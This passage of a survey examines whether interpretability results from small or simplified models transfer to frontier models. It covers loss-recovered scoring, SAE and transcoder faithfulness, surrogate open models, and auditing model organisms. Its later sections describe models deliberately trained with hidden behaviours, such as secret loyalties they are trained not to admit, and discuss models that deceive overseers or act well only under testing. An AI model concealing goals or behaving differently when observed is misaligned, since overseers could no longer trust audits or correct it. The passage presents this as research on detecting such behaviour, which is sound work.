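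Madsen and colleagues used small models to predict how readable the large one would be, and their forecasts were close on three of four measures. The small models were a worse guide to training the large one. At a billion weights, a schedule that gradually hid more of the text gave slightly better results, but in the full model it seems to have cut general-knowledge test scores by about a quarter from their peak. Late in the same run, the named and unnamed concepts also began to overlap, which makes it harder to tell what each contributes. There had been no sign of this overlap in the smaller models.

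## Explanations that perform like a weaker model

Sparse and concept-based models give up some capability so that people can interpret them. A similar loss occurs when researchers explain an ordinary strong model. If they replace part of the model with their explanation of that part, the model often predicts text only as well as a much weaker one. The explanation may then cover only what the weaker model could also do, even though it came from the strong one.

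### Loss recovered

Researchers usually score this kind of test by the loss recovered:

(baseline loss − explanation's loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

The baseline is the loss with the part disabled, or the loss of a very crude model. An explanation that does no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that does as well as the original scores 100%.

Suppose the baseline loss is 10.8, which is about what a model would get by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. The model's own loss is 2.8, and with the explanation in place it is 3.6. The explanation has recovered

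(10.8 − 3.6) / (10.8 − 2.8) = 7.2 / 8 = 90%

This sounds nearly complete, but loss falls very slowly as developers spend more computing power on training. If it is proportional to compute^(−0.05), ten times the compute lowers it by only 11%. The difference in compute between a model with a loss of 2.8 and one with a loss of 3.6 is then a factor of

(3.6 / 2.8)^(1/0.05) ≈ 1.286^20 ≈ 150

The same calculation for other scores gives:

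| Loss recovered | Loss | An equally good model needs less compute by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.80 | 50 million |
| 90% | 3.60 | 150 |
| 95% | 3.20 | 14 |
| 98% | 2.96 | 3 |
| 99% | 2.88 | 1.8 |

The exact factors depend on the curve, including how much of the loss can never be removed because text is partly unpredictable. But whenever loss falls more and more slowly with compute, most of the compute goes into the last few percent of improvement.

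The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued that linear scales therefore make SAEs look much better than they are. On a linear scale, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 equals one from 4.5 to 5.0, but with the exponent above, the first cancels a 300-fold increase in compute and the second an 8-fold one. He considers loss recovered the worst of these scales, because nobody can convert it into anything meaningful without knowing the baseline and the model's original loss, which papers don't always report.

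### GPT-4 with its activations rewritten

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

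The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against a baseline with those activations set to zero. Zeroing them damages the model so much that even a poor explanation can score well, which is why the researchers proposed the comparison with compute.

The 10% figure is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show which abilities GPT-4 lost. The altered model might have been slightly worse at everything, or it might have kept its grammar and lost its hardest skills. Bushnaq sensibly suggests that researchers spend time talking to the altered model to find out.

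In other respects the figure is generous. It covers a single layer, but tracing a circuit requires SAEs in several layers at once, which could degrade the model further. Someone also has to describe the features to turn a reconstruction into an explanation, and the descriptions lose information too. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "active on *stop*" is much too broad, but it scored highly on an automated test. They say this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

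They also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With the same number of features active at once, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the SAEs grew. An SAE of a size that works well on a small model may therefore leave out more of a large one.

Newer tests tend to measure whether the altered model still behaves the same, so their results don't convert directly into compute. Many use transcoders, which imitate MLP blocks. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature detected at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. When researchers replaced every MLP block in a language model with a cross-layer transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of prompts, according to Barez and colleagues. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer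 Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer performed almost normally when only late layers were replaced, but got worse when the replacement covered all layers and all parts of the image.

Replacing parts of a model with transcoders doesn't always make its output much worse, at least when people judge the output by eye. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLP blocks it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, left the attention heads alone, and tested the result on 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical, even though at most about 1.2% of a transcoder's features were active at a time. A language model's loss is a stricter test because it reflects small changes in every prediction.

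Circuit diagrams can hide such losses by including error nodes, which add back whatever the features missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a replacement model reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt only because these nodes absorb the difference. The survey also describes circuits of SAE features found by Marks and colleagues. Those small enough for people to interpret had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit did as well as the whole model. Removing the main error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features still depended on unexplained computation.

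### How much of a model must an explanation cover?

This was a central dispute in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate. AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris doubted that reverse-engineering models from their parts was close to being useful, while Neel Nanda defended the approach.

The sceptics pointed out that GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement in loss over the usual baselines, which are models that use only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. An explanation can therefore score well without including anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2. By their rough estimate, an explanation that covered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would amount to a model no better than GPT-3.5. They worried that a 90% explanation would cover only abilities that had never been a safety concern, and thought an explanation of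 a large model would need to reach about 99%.

Nanda asked whether it would help to measure how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation covers. The sceptics replied that this only rescales the same score and doesn't settle how high the score has to be.

Explanations of single components fell far short of 99%. Nanda's best example was a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. When restricted to behaviour resembling copy suppression, the head kept 77% of its effect on loss, but under a more specific account it kept only 30–40%. One participant suggested that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of induction heads. Another thought this possible for large models but expected a far higher figure for small attention-only ones. The sceptics then guessed that code that did only strict induction would recover 10–20% of such a head's effect on loss. If the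 share depends on the model, "it does induction" could explain much more of a head in a two-layer model than of a similar-looking head in a large one.

The participants also discussed a test aimed directly at the strong model's advantage:

1. Choose a task that small models can't do, such as hard exam questions.
2. Find a circuit in the large model for that task and disable everything else.
3. Check whether at least 80% of the large model's advantage over the small one survives.

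The sceptics expected this to fail. They also thought success wouldn't be enough, because finding the important heads doesn't explain what they do. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, had found the components that mattered in Chinchilla but could only partly explain what information the heads used.

#### The case for partial explanations

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but still doubted that an explanation needs to reach 99%. He thinks of models as large collections of dull heuristics that interact in messy ways, so he would be surprised if anyone could explain that much. Explaining one important part, or the gist, might be enough to be useful. For instance, he suggested trying to explain why a chat model refuses a request and using the answer to change its behaviour.

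He also questioned whether a low score necessarily means the explanation is wrong. Replacing a head's output with an idealised version gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and this disruption could cause some of the lost performance. The sceptics saw no reason to assume so, since the explanation might be wrong in an important way. Retraining the rest of the model around the explanation could help distinguish the two possibilities, though Nanda expected difficulties with that as well.

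He thought that most of what matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. If so, researchers could study those places and ignore most of the loss. He cited evidence that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, but that research used models much smaller than GPT-3.5.

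This argument supports partial explanations that cover what a strong model does better than a weaker one. Such an explanation could be valuable even if it covers only 20% of the strong model's performance, while one that covers 90% could miss all of these improvements. The overall score can't distinguish these cases, so answering the sceptics requires a separate test on tasks where the strong model does better.

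How complete an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Nanda agreed that certifying a model as safe by listing all its features and finding none deceptive would require something like 99.9%. A commenter on the debate suggested that explanations should be precise but needn't be complete. Finding that a small set of variables almost completely determines another part of the network rules out many possible mechanisms, even if nobody yet understands the rest.

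### Vaintrob's "Koan"

Dmitry Vaintrob, who also works on interpretability, argues that people can interpret a neural network only at a chosen level of precision. A colleague named this "Dmitry's koan", after the paradoxical sayings used in Zen teaching.

He illustrates it with two absurd extremes. A table of which tokens tend to follow each sequence of two or three tokens accounts for almost all of the drop in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion weights, but nobody would say that the table explains Llama. At the other extreme, an explanation that reproduced the model's loss exactly would have to include every accident of training, such as the circuits that store a few quotations from obscure fan fiction. Those circuits do lower the loss, even on new text that contains the quotations, but understanding them all would be pointless.

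Between these extremes, Vaintrob suggests using other models to choose the level, with the difference in loss between a weak model and the best available one as a natural scale for judging what matters in the weak one. He also says a feature-by-feature explanation of a future Claude model that performed as well as Claude 2 would be a massive triumph. The sceptics in the 2023 debate would ask whether it contained anything that Claude 2 lacked.

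His other proposal is to make a weaker version of the model under study:

1. Choose a loss somewhat higher than the model's own.
2. Search for random settings of the weights that have this loss and stay near the trained ones. An existing algorithm does this by combining ordinary training steps with random noise.
3. Repeat the interpretability experiment on the degraded model and see whether the finding survives.

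He expects the noise to destroy circuits that take up a lot of information but do little to reduce the loss, such as those that store memorised quotations, and to leave the general ones intact. He thinks earlier training snapshots would be a worse choice because models often learn less general behaviours before more general ones.

A degraded model would differ from the weak models researchers usually study because it starts with the strong model's circuits, whereas a small model trained separately may solve a task in its own way. But it would tend to lose whatever affects average loss least, which could include a rare ability that people care about. Vaintrob acknowledges that loss may not be the best measure of precision and offers the method as a proposal for experiments.

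### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that matches a model's loss or predictions on ordinary text may not match them on other text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}. The strings had 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep, and the models had to choose the right closing bracket. The first layer seemed to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to attend to the most recent bracket still open.

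To understand the second attention head, the researchers simplified its queries and keys by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most, a common way to make activations easier to plot and interpret. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect.

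The original model was right about 75% of the time when nesting was deeper than in training. A simplified version with eight dimensions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Another simplified version, in which the attention head put all its attention on one token, did slightly better than the original. Relying on these versions would therefore have led someone to underestimate the original in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

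The few strongest directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which were usually enough for familiar strings. The simplification dropped finer distinctions because they accounted for little of the variation, but the model needed them for new strings. Adding unfamiliar strings to the data used for simplifying might help, though the simplification could still drop a weakly represented feature.

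Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they simplified a head, the model's predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. The gaps were largest for predictions of words that had already appeared. Simplifying one head cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages, and further tests suggested that this head was an induction head.

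All these models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps, as it did for some pruned circuits in weight-sparse models. The pattern is a particular problem for interpretability because people want explanations partly to predict what a model will do in untested situations.

### Transcoders that skip steps

An explanation can also match a model's outputs perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this with a network whose mechanism the researchers built by hand. It takes four yes-or-no inputs and computes

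(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

where XOR is exclusive-or, the rule for the lamp with two switches. Neurons in the first layer detect whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*. A neuron in the second layer then combines these results.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate both layers. It reproduced their outputs for all 16 possible inputs but used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The real network can't produce the answer when its second-layer neuron is disabled, so a circuit diagram based on the transcoder would leave out an essential step.

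The training objective penalises the transcoder for having many features active, but letting an active feature write to more layers adds little or nothing to the penalty. The transcoder can therefore lower its penalty by replacing a two-step computation with a one-step shortcut.

Real language models show signs of the same problem. In Gemma 2 2B, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the top prediction to features in the first two layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the contributions built up steadily through the network. This evidence is preliminary because nobody knows the true circuits. Transcoders that imitate only one layer can have this problem too. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder can use a different mechanism from a one-layer network that computes absolute values and still match its outputs.

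When the researchers first posted their results, one reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two machines can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, and no input would reveal the difference. The method still matters for transfer, because if a strong model works something out in several steps and the transcoder shows a lookup, researchers might wrongly conclude that the strong model does the same thing as a weak one that has memorised the answers.

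### A network with 432 weights

One response to these difficulties is to insist on complete explanations and start with very small models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, took this approach with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that Jacob Hilton announced in January 2026. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but had not succeeded.

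Both learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a small memory *h* after each number *x*:

new *h* = ReLU(*W*·*h* + *v*·*x*)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position.

| Memory size | List length | Weights | Accuracy | Fully explained? |
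|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

ARC has an unusually exact standard for an explanation. It must be an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights, without running the network on examples and counting its mistakes. One test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as one made by sampling examples with the same amount of compute.

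A stricter test adds up surprise in bits. The total grows each time the explanation relies on a fact about the weights that could have been otherwise, such as a weight being positive, and it also includes any part of the network's accuracy left unexplained. For full understanding, the total can't exceed the number of bits that training needed to select the network.

The ten-weight network passes. ARC checked the flat pieces that make up its output one by one. The analysis predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. It has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly as much as training had to supply.

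The same approach can't work for much deeper networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to keep the work manageable. For the 432-weight one, it looked for features, as researchers do in language models, and found some clear ones. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another tracks how much the latest number has raised the maximum. Others compute the maximum with one particular number left out, which helps because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out.

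ARC extended this idea and built a network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade network, which has 22 neurons in its memory instead of 16. Five of the trained neurons had fairly simple connections, while most of the other 11 were densely connected. ARC also had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grew as it considered more complex neurons. Despite these gaps, the explanation would seem, by the usual score, to have recovered more than 100% of the trained network's performance.

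Readers who tried the challenge found more structure. One described four of the neurons in terms of the largest number, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the memory follows a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the angle indicates a position. ARC asked this reader whether the finding could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy. The reader was getting closer but had not yet produced one.

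## Small open models as stand-ins for frontier models

Researchers outside the big AI companies can't inspect the weights of most frontier models. They send text to a company's server and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. Circuit analysis and SAEs need a model's activations, so outside researchers apply these methods to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope the findings also hold for closed ones.

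Some methods use a stand-in by design. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) estimates which parts of a prompt led a closed model to write a particular text. It uses a smaller open model to calculate how probable that text would be if the prompt were different. The result describes how the small model depends on the prompt, so it explains the closed model only if both depend on the prompt in the same way.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured how often assumptions like this hold. They use "surrogate" for the model that researchers can study and "target" for the model that researchers want to know about.

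### Answers, reasons and internal responses

The researchers used questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Their main test, BoolQ, has 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. A model's answer is then a single number, the log-odds:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false")

It is positive if the model leans towards "true", and larger if the model is more confident. Anyone who can see the probabilities of both words can calculate it, even for a closed model.

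*Agreement on answers* is the squared correlation, *r*², between two models' log-odds across all questions. It is 1 if one model's log-odds are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

*Agreement on reasons* concerns which parts of the prompt drive the answer. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change:

Δℓ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

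If a model gives "true" a probability of 80% and "false" 10%, ℓ is about 2.1. If removing a sentence changes these probabilities to 30% and 60%, ℓ falls to about −0.7. The sentence has a Δℓ of 2.8, so it pushed the model strongly towards "true". Agreement on reasons is the *r*² between two models' Δℓ values across all the sentences.

*Agreement on internal responses* requires access to both models' activations. If *z* is a model's final vector and *v* is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then ℓ = *z* · *v*. Removing a sentence changes *z* by Δ*z*, so

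Δℓ = Δ*z* · *v* = ‖Δ*z*‖ × ‖*v*‖ × cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

The length of *v* is fixed for each model, so a sentence's effect depends on how far removing it moves the vector and how much of that movement is in the direction that matters for the answer. The researchers compared models on both quantities and on how much attention each sentence received.

The study tested eleven models from four families. The open ones were four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama models with 8 or 70 billion, and Llama 4 Maverick. The closed ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers could run only the Qwen models and the smallest Llama on their own hardware, so the comparisons of model internals cover only these five.

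### The same answer for different reasons

On BoolQ, the median agreement across the 55 pairs of models was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for reasons. For pairs with one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40, counting the larger Llamas as closed because the team accessed them through a server. Two models can therefore agree on most answers but differ a good deal on which sentences matter.

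Random variation between runs explains very little of the shortfall. Even with that variation, every pair could have reached at least 0.91 on reasons. Some of the agreement is uninformative, because removing the question tends to push every model away from its answer, whatever the question is. But the models do share some of their reasons. When Chlenski and colleagues counted only sentences from the passages, agreement on reasons was 0.40, compared with 0.02 when they shuffled the effects among similar sentences.

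Agreement about reasons was lower when the questions were more precise, falling to 0.17 when single words were removed instead of sentences. The researchers also rewrote the instructions before the question in a test of whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers (0.84), but the new instructions shifted their answers in almost unrelated ways (at most 0.10).

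### Why attention is a poor guide

The five open models attended to much the same sentences. The median *r*² for average attention between pairs of models was 0.90, and the lowest was 0.75. But one model's attention barely predicted another model's reasons, with a median *r*² of 0.002.

This is partly because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer either way. Sentences that support "true" and sentences that support "false" may therefore receive equal attention. But ignoring the direction of the effects helps only a little. Average attention then explains 20% of the variation in effect size, and about 13% for sentences from the passages.

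An attention weight measures only how much a head draws on a token, not what information the head copies or what later layers do with it. Two models can therefore attend to the same sentence but make different inferences from it.

The other internal measurements show a similar pattern. Agreement between models was 0.84 for how far removing a sentence moved the final vector, but only 0.20 for how that movement lined up with the true–false direction. Much of the agreement on distance came from the prompt's layout, because removing part of the instructions moves every model's vector a long way. For passage sentences, the agreement figures were 0.60 for distance and 0.14 for direction.

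The researchers call this an access–validity inversion, because the signals that require the most access to a model are less useful here than what outsiders can measure by editing the prompt. Finding the same attention pattern in a small open model and a large one is therefore weak evidence that they reach their answers the same way. Even if strong models' representations converge, as Huh and colleagues argue, the models may use them differently.

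### Surrogates that are often wrong

The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens, in both its answers and its reasons. It barely separated questions whose answer is "true" from those whose answer is "false", while every model with at least 3 billion parameters separated them clearly. But it attended to the same parts of the prompt as the larger Qwens, so it would have seemed a good surrogate to someone who compared only attention.

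One outlier can't establish whether its size or its inaccuracy is to blame. The results for the other models are more informative when broken down by whether both models were right:

| Questions included | Agreement on answers | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 |
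| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the last two rows, models agree more on reasons than on answers, mostly because the first column measures something different there. Suppose two models' log-odds are centred on +5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", with half the questions of each kind, and vary independently around those centres with a standard deviation of 2. Their *r*² is still 0.74, because both models can tell the two kinds of question apart. Among questions with the same correct answer, it is zero. The high score for answers therefore largely measures whether both models get the answer right, while the low scores in the last two rows show that they differ in confidence.

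Agreement on reasons doesn't get this boost, since Δℓ compares a model with itself on the same question. Even so, the agreement rises from 0.43 to between 0.51 and 0.56 when both models are right. So a surrogate seems to predict a target's reasons better on questions that both answer correctly. The cause may be the passage rather than correctness itself, because a passage that states the answer plainly makes both models more likely to be right and gives both an obvious sentence to rely on.

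This is a problem for learning from models that are often wrong, because the more mistakes a surrogate makes, the fewer questions both models get right. The last two rows also leave out the questions that only the target gets right, which are its whole advantage.

Chlenski and colleagues provide direct evidence about the opposite case, in which the target is wrong. They looked at questions where the 14-billion-weight Qwen's answer depended heavily on one sentence of the passage. When a target and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models relied most on the same sentence 66–80% of the time, depending on the target. When the target was wrong but Qwen was right, this fell to 40–49%. A surrogate can therefore help explain a target's mistakes, but it is much less useful when it doesn't make the same ones.

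### When a surrogate works better

The same analysis suggests a way to tell which questions a surrogate can help with. For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the surrogate's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third of questions by this measure, Qwen picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. For the top third, picking a sentence at random would be right 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would be right 63% of the time.

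Llama with 8 billion weights is smaller and less accurate than this Qwen but did nearly as well. It matched the larger models on 70–84% of the questions in its own top third. A somewhat weaker model can therefore be a useful surrogate when the reason for an answer is easy to locate. Neither surrogate's confidence helped identify these questions for any of the six targets.

The surrogate answered "true" to most of the top-third questions. A true statement usually has one sentence that supports it, while a false one may be false because of something the passage doesn't mention. Removing sentences can't reveal that kind of omission.

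Agreement on answers also helps in choosing among surrogates. Pairs of models that agreed more on answers nearly always agreed more on reasons too (rank correlation 0.94). *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) studied AI agents, which take actions such as calling a software tool. It used one model to identify what had caused another's actions, but models that would have acted more similarly were not always better at this. On one measure, two small Granite models did better than the acting model itself. However, the test scored models against sources that outside annotators had marked as the causes, so a model could do well by recognising what *should* have prompted an action, even if something else did.

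### What classification leaves out

True-or-false questions make the comparison possible because they reduce a model's behaviour to one number, but they leave out most of what people use language models for. A model makes thousands of choices when it writes an essay or a program, and there is no obvious equivalent of ℓ for the result. Chlenski and colleagues found broadly the same pattern on questions with three or four possible answers, but did not test open-ended writing.

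The test takes each model's answer from a single prediction, with no reasoning written out beforehand. If a strong model does better because it can work through a problem in several steps, the test can't compare that process with a weaker model's. Removing sentences from a passage shows which inputs matter but not which circuit processes them, and the remaining text may no longer make sense.

The researchers had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 models because they don't provide token probabilities. The study therefore tests the use of open models to explain closed models, but not the most capable ones.

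### Small models with a planted behaviour

Researchers also use small open models to test interpretability methods. Nobody knows what a method should find in an ordinary model, so researchers train an unusual behaviour into a model and check whether the method can detect it. They call the result a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

Here, the success of a method has to transfer, rather than a mechanism. A method that finds the planted behaviour should also find behaviours that arose naturally. Whether it does depends on whether planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones.

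The usual way to plant a behaviour is narrow fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on data about a single subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to detect. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave bad medical or financial advice, some hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats.

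They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer:

δ = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before)

When the researchers translated δ into tokens, typically between 20% and 80% of the top ones were related to the training data, even though nothing in these texts calls for the planted behaviour. If fine-tuning affected only that behaviour, δ should have revealed little about it. They also added a multiple of δ to a model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. With this addition, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about a cosy cat coffee.

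Given these results and allowed to put five prompts to the models, GPT-5 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. Without the results, it identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

#### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by always making words about cakes more likely, even before the topic of a text is clear. They tested this by replacing the component of each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding component from the original model. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the bias was a harmful side effect.

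Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten about the planted false facts weakened them greatly, and with equal numbers of each, the detection method mostly failed. The models also learned these facts less well, especially one of the Llama models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

A method may succeed on these models by detecting traces left as a side effect of how researchers made them. The traces also appeared in larger models, so small size isn't the main problem.

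### The same behaviour, trained in seven ways

A model that shows its planted behaviour more often may also be easier to interpret, which complicates comparisons between training methods. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this by matching how often models showed each behaviour. They trained 61 models with about 1 billion weights, starting from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with one of three harmless behaviours:

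- giving false advice about baking cakes
- favouring Italian food
- mentioning submarines in discussions of military subjects

They used three kinds of training data: example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, and pairs of responses, one of which the model learns to prefer. They used each kind both alone and mixed equally with unrelated data, which makes six training methods. In the seventh, they repeated a stage of OLMo's original training but changed or added up to 2.5% of the data to favour the behaviour. This was meant to resemble how a behaviour might arise by accident.

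They adjusted the training until every version showed its behaviour about equally often. For example, the versions of OLMo that favoured Italian food did so in 9–15% of answers to relevant prompts. Every model showed its behaviour only rarely on other prompts.

The team also trained 96 "student" models on responses written by models that already had one of the behaviours. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher.

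They then tried several interpretability methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Here it received the differences between the altered model's activations and the original's, on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. A second language model used its answers to guess what the behaviour was. These are the shares of correct guesses:

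| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, within the original training stage | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on preferred responses | 5.6% |

The method's success therefore depended heavily on how the model learned the behaviour. The behaviour was about equally strong either way, but the more realistic training made it much harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students are hard to interpret because they learn from a teacher's ordinary responses instead of from unnatural training data, so there is less of a tell-tale style to detect.

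Their other results were less consistent. Which training method made a behaviour easiest to find often depended on the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability method. Even new training data for the same behaviour changed the results. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, so the variation isn't just chance, but they checked this only for the cake advice.

Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked well for Minder and colleagues, was also unreliable. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and had little effect in four. Mixing also weakened the false facts in the earlier study, which may explain some of its benefit there.

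SAEs did worst. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models gave a result above the noise level, and only barely. That could be due to the particular SAE, which covered a single layer of Gemma.

All of these models are small, and none has a behaviour as complex as deception. But training methods also matter in larger models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours that are more worrying, such as secret political loyalties, in versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator tried to discover each behaviour. Tools that use a model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on those trained on example conversations. The researchers didn't match how often the models showed their behaviours,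 so differences in the behaviours' strength may explain part of the gap between the groups.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

If a method finds a planted behaviour, it can probably find similar ones planted in the same way in the same base model. These studies vary so much that it is hard to predict much more than that, even for another small model. The best results also generally required comparison with the original model, and auditors of a frontier model may not have a version that differs only in the behaviour they are looking for.

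A method's failure on a small model may be more informative than its success. If it can't find a strongly imprinted behaviour even with the original model available, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one without that model. However, the method might work better on a larger model with clearer concepts.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested methods on behaviours that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising responses from Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion), then edited the prompts to find the causes. For instance, given a short piece of code that returns a random number from 2 to 11, Gemma usually gave 9 as the highest possible value. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

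Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. It saw the original conversation and could also use one of three tools for reading activations: activation oracles, SAEs, or a network that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model, although all three kinds had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier studies. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

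This task differs from discovering a hidden behaviour, so the tools' failure here doesn't prove that they would miss a natural one. The conversation also contained many of the clues that the tools might have provided. But Karvonen and colleagues found a more specific reason for the failure. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The tool that describes activations in words made that causal link in 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. An investigator can often identify a planted love of cats by noticing that cats keep coming up, but noticing that Gemma represents the word "max" doesn't establish that the word caused its mistake.

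## Behaviours that only capable models show

The behaviours people most want explained in strong models, such as deceiving an overseer or behaving well only during tests, may never arise in a weak model on their own. A small model with a secret loyalty, for example, has it only because someone trained it in. If the behaviours don't arise in a weak model, even a perfect explanation of that model would not explain them.

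This objection applies even when the research is sound. Suppose a team accounts for every weight in a small language model and correctly finds no mechanism that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. A larger model could still have acquired one along with its other abilities. People may find the result reassuring anyway, especially once they remember it as "researchers looked inside a language model and found nothing". An auditing method can also give false reassurance. Clearing a hundred small models that couldn't hide anything doesn't show whether the method would catch a model that could.

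Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit, which had no working counterpart in the smaller models of its family, was a harmless example. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is more serious, because developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The objection is weaker if small models show early forms of these behaviours, or if methods developed on small models also work on large ones, even when the small models lack the behaviours.

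### Reporting an injected concept

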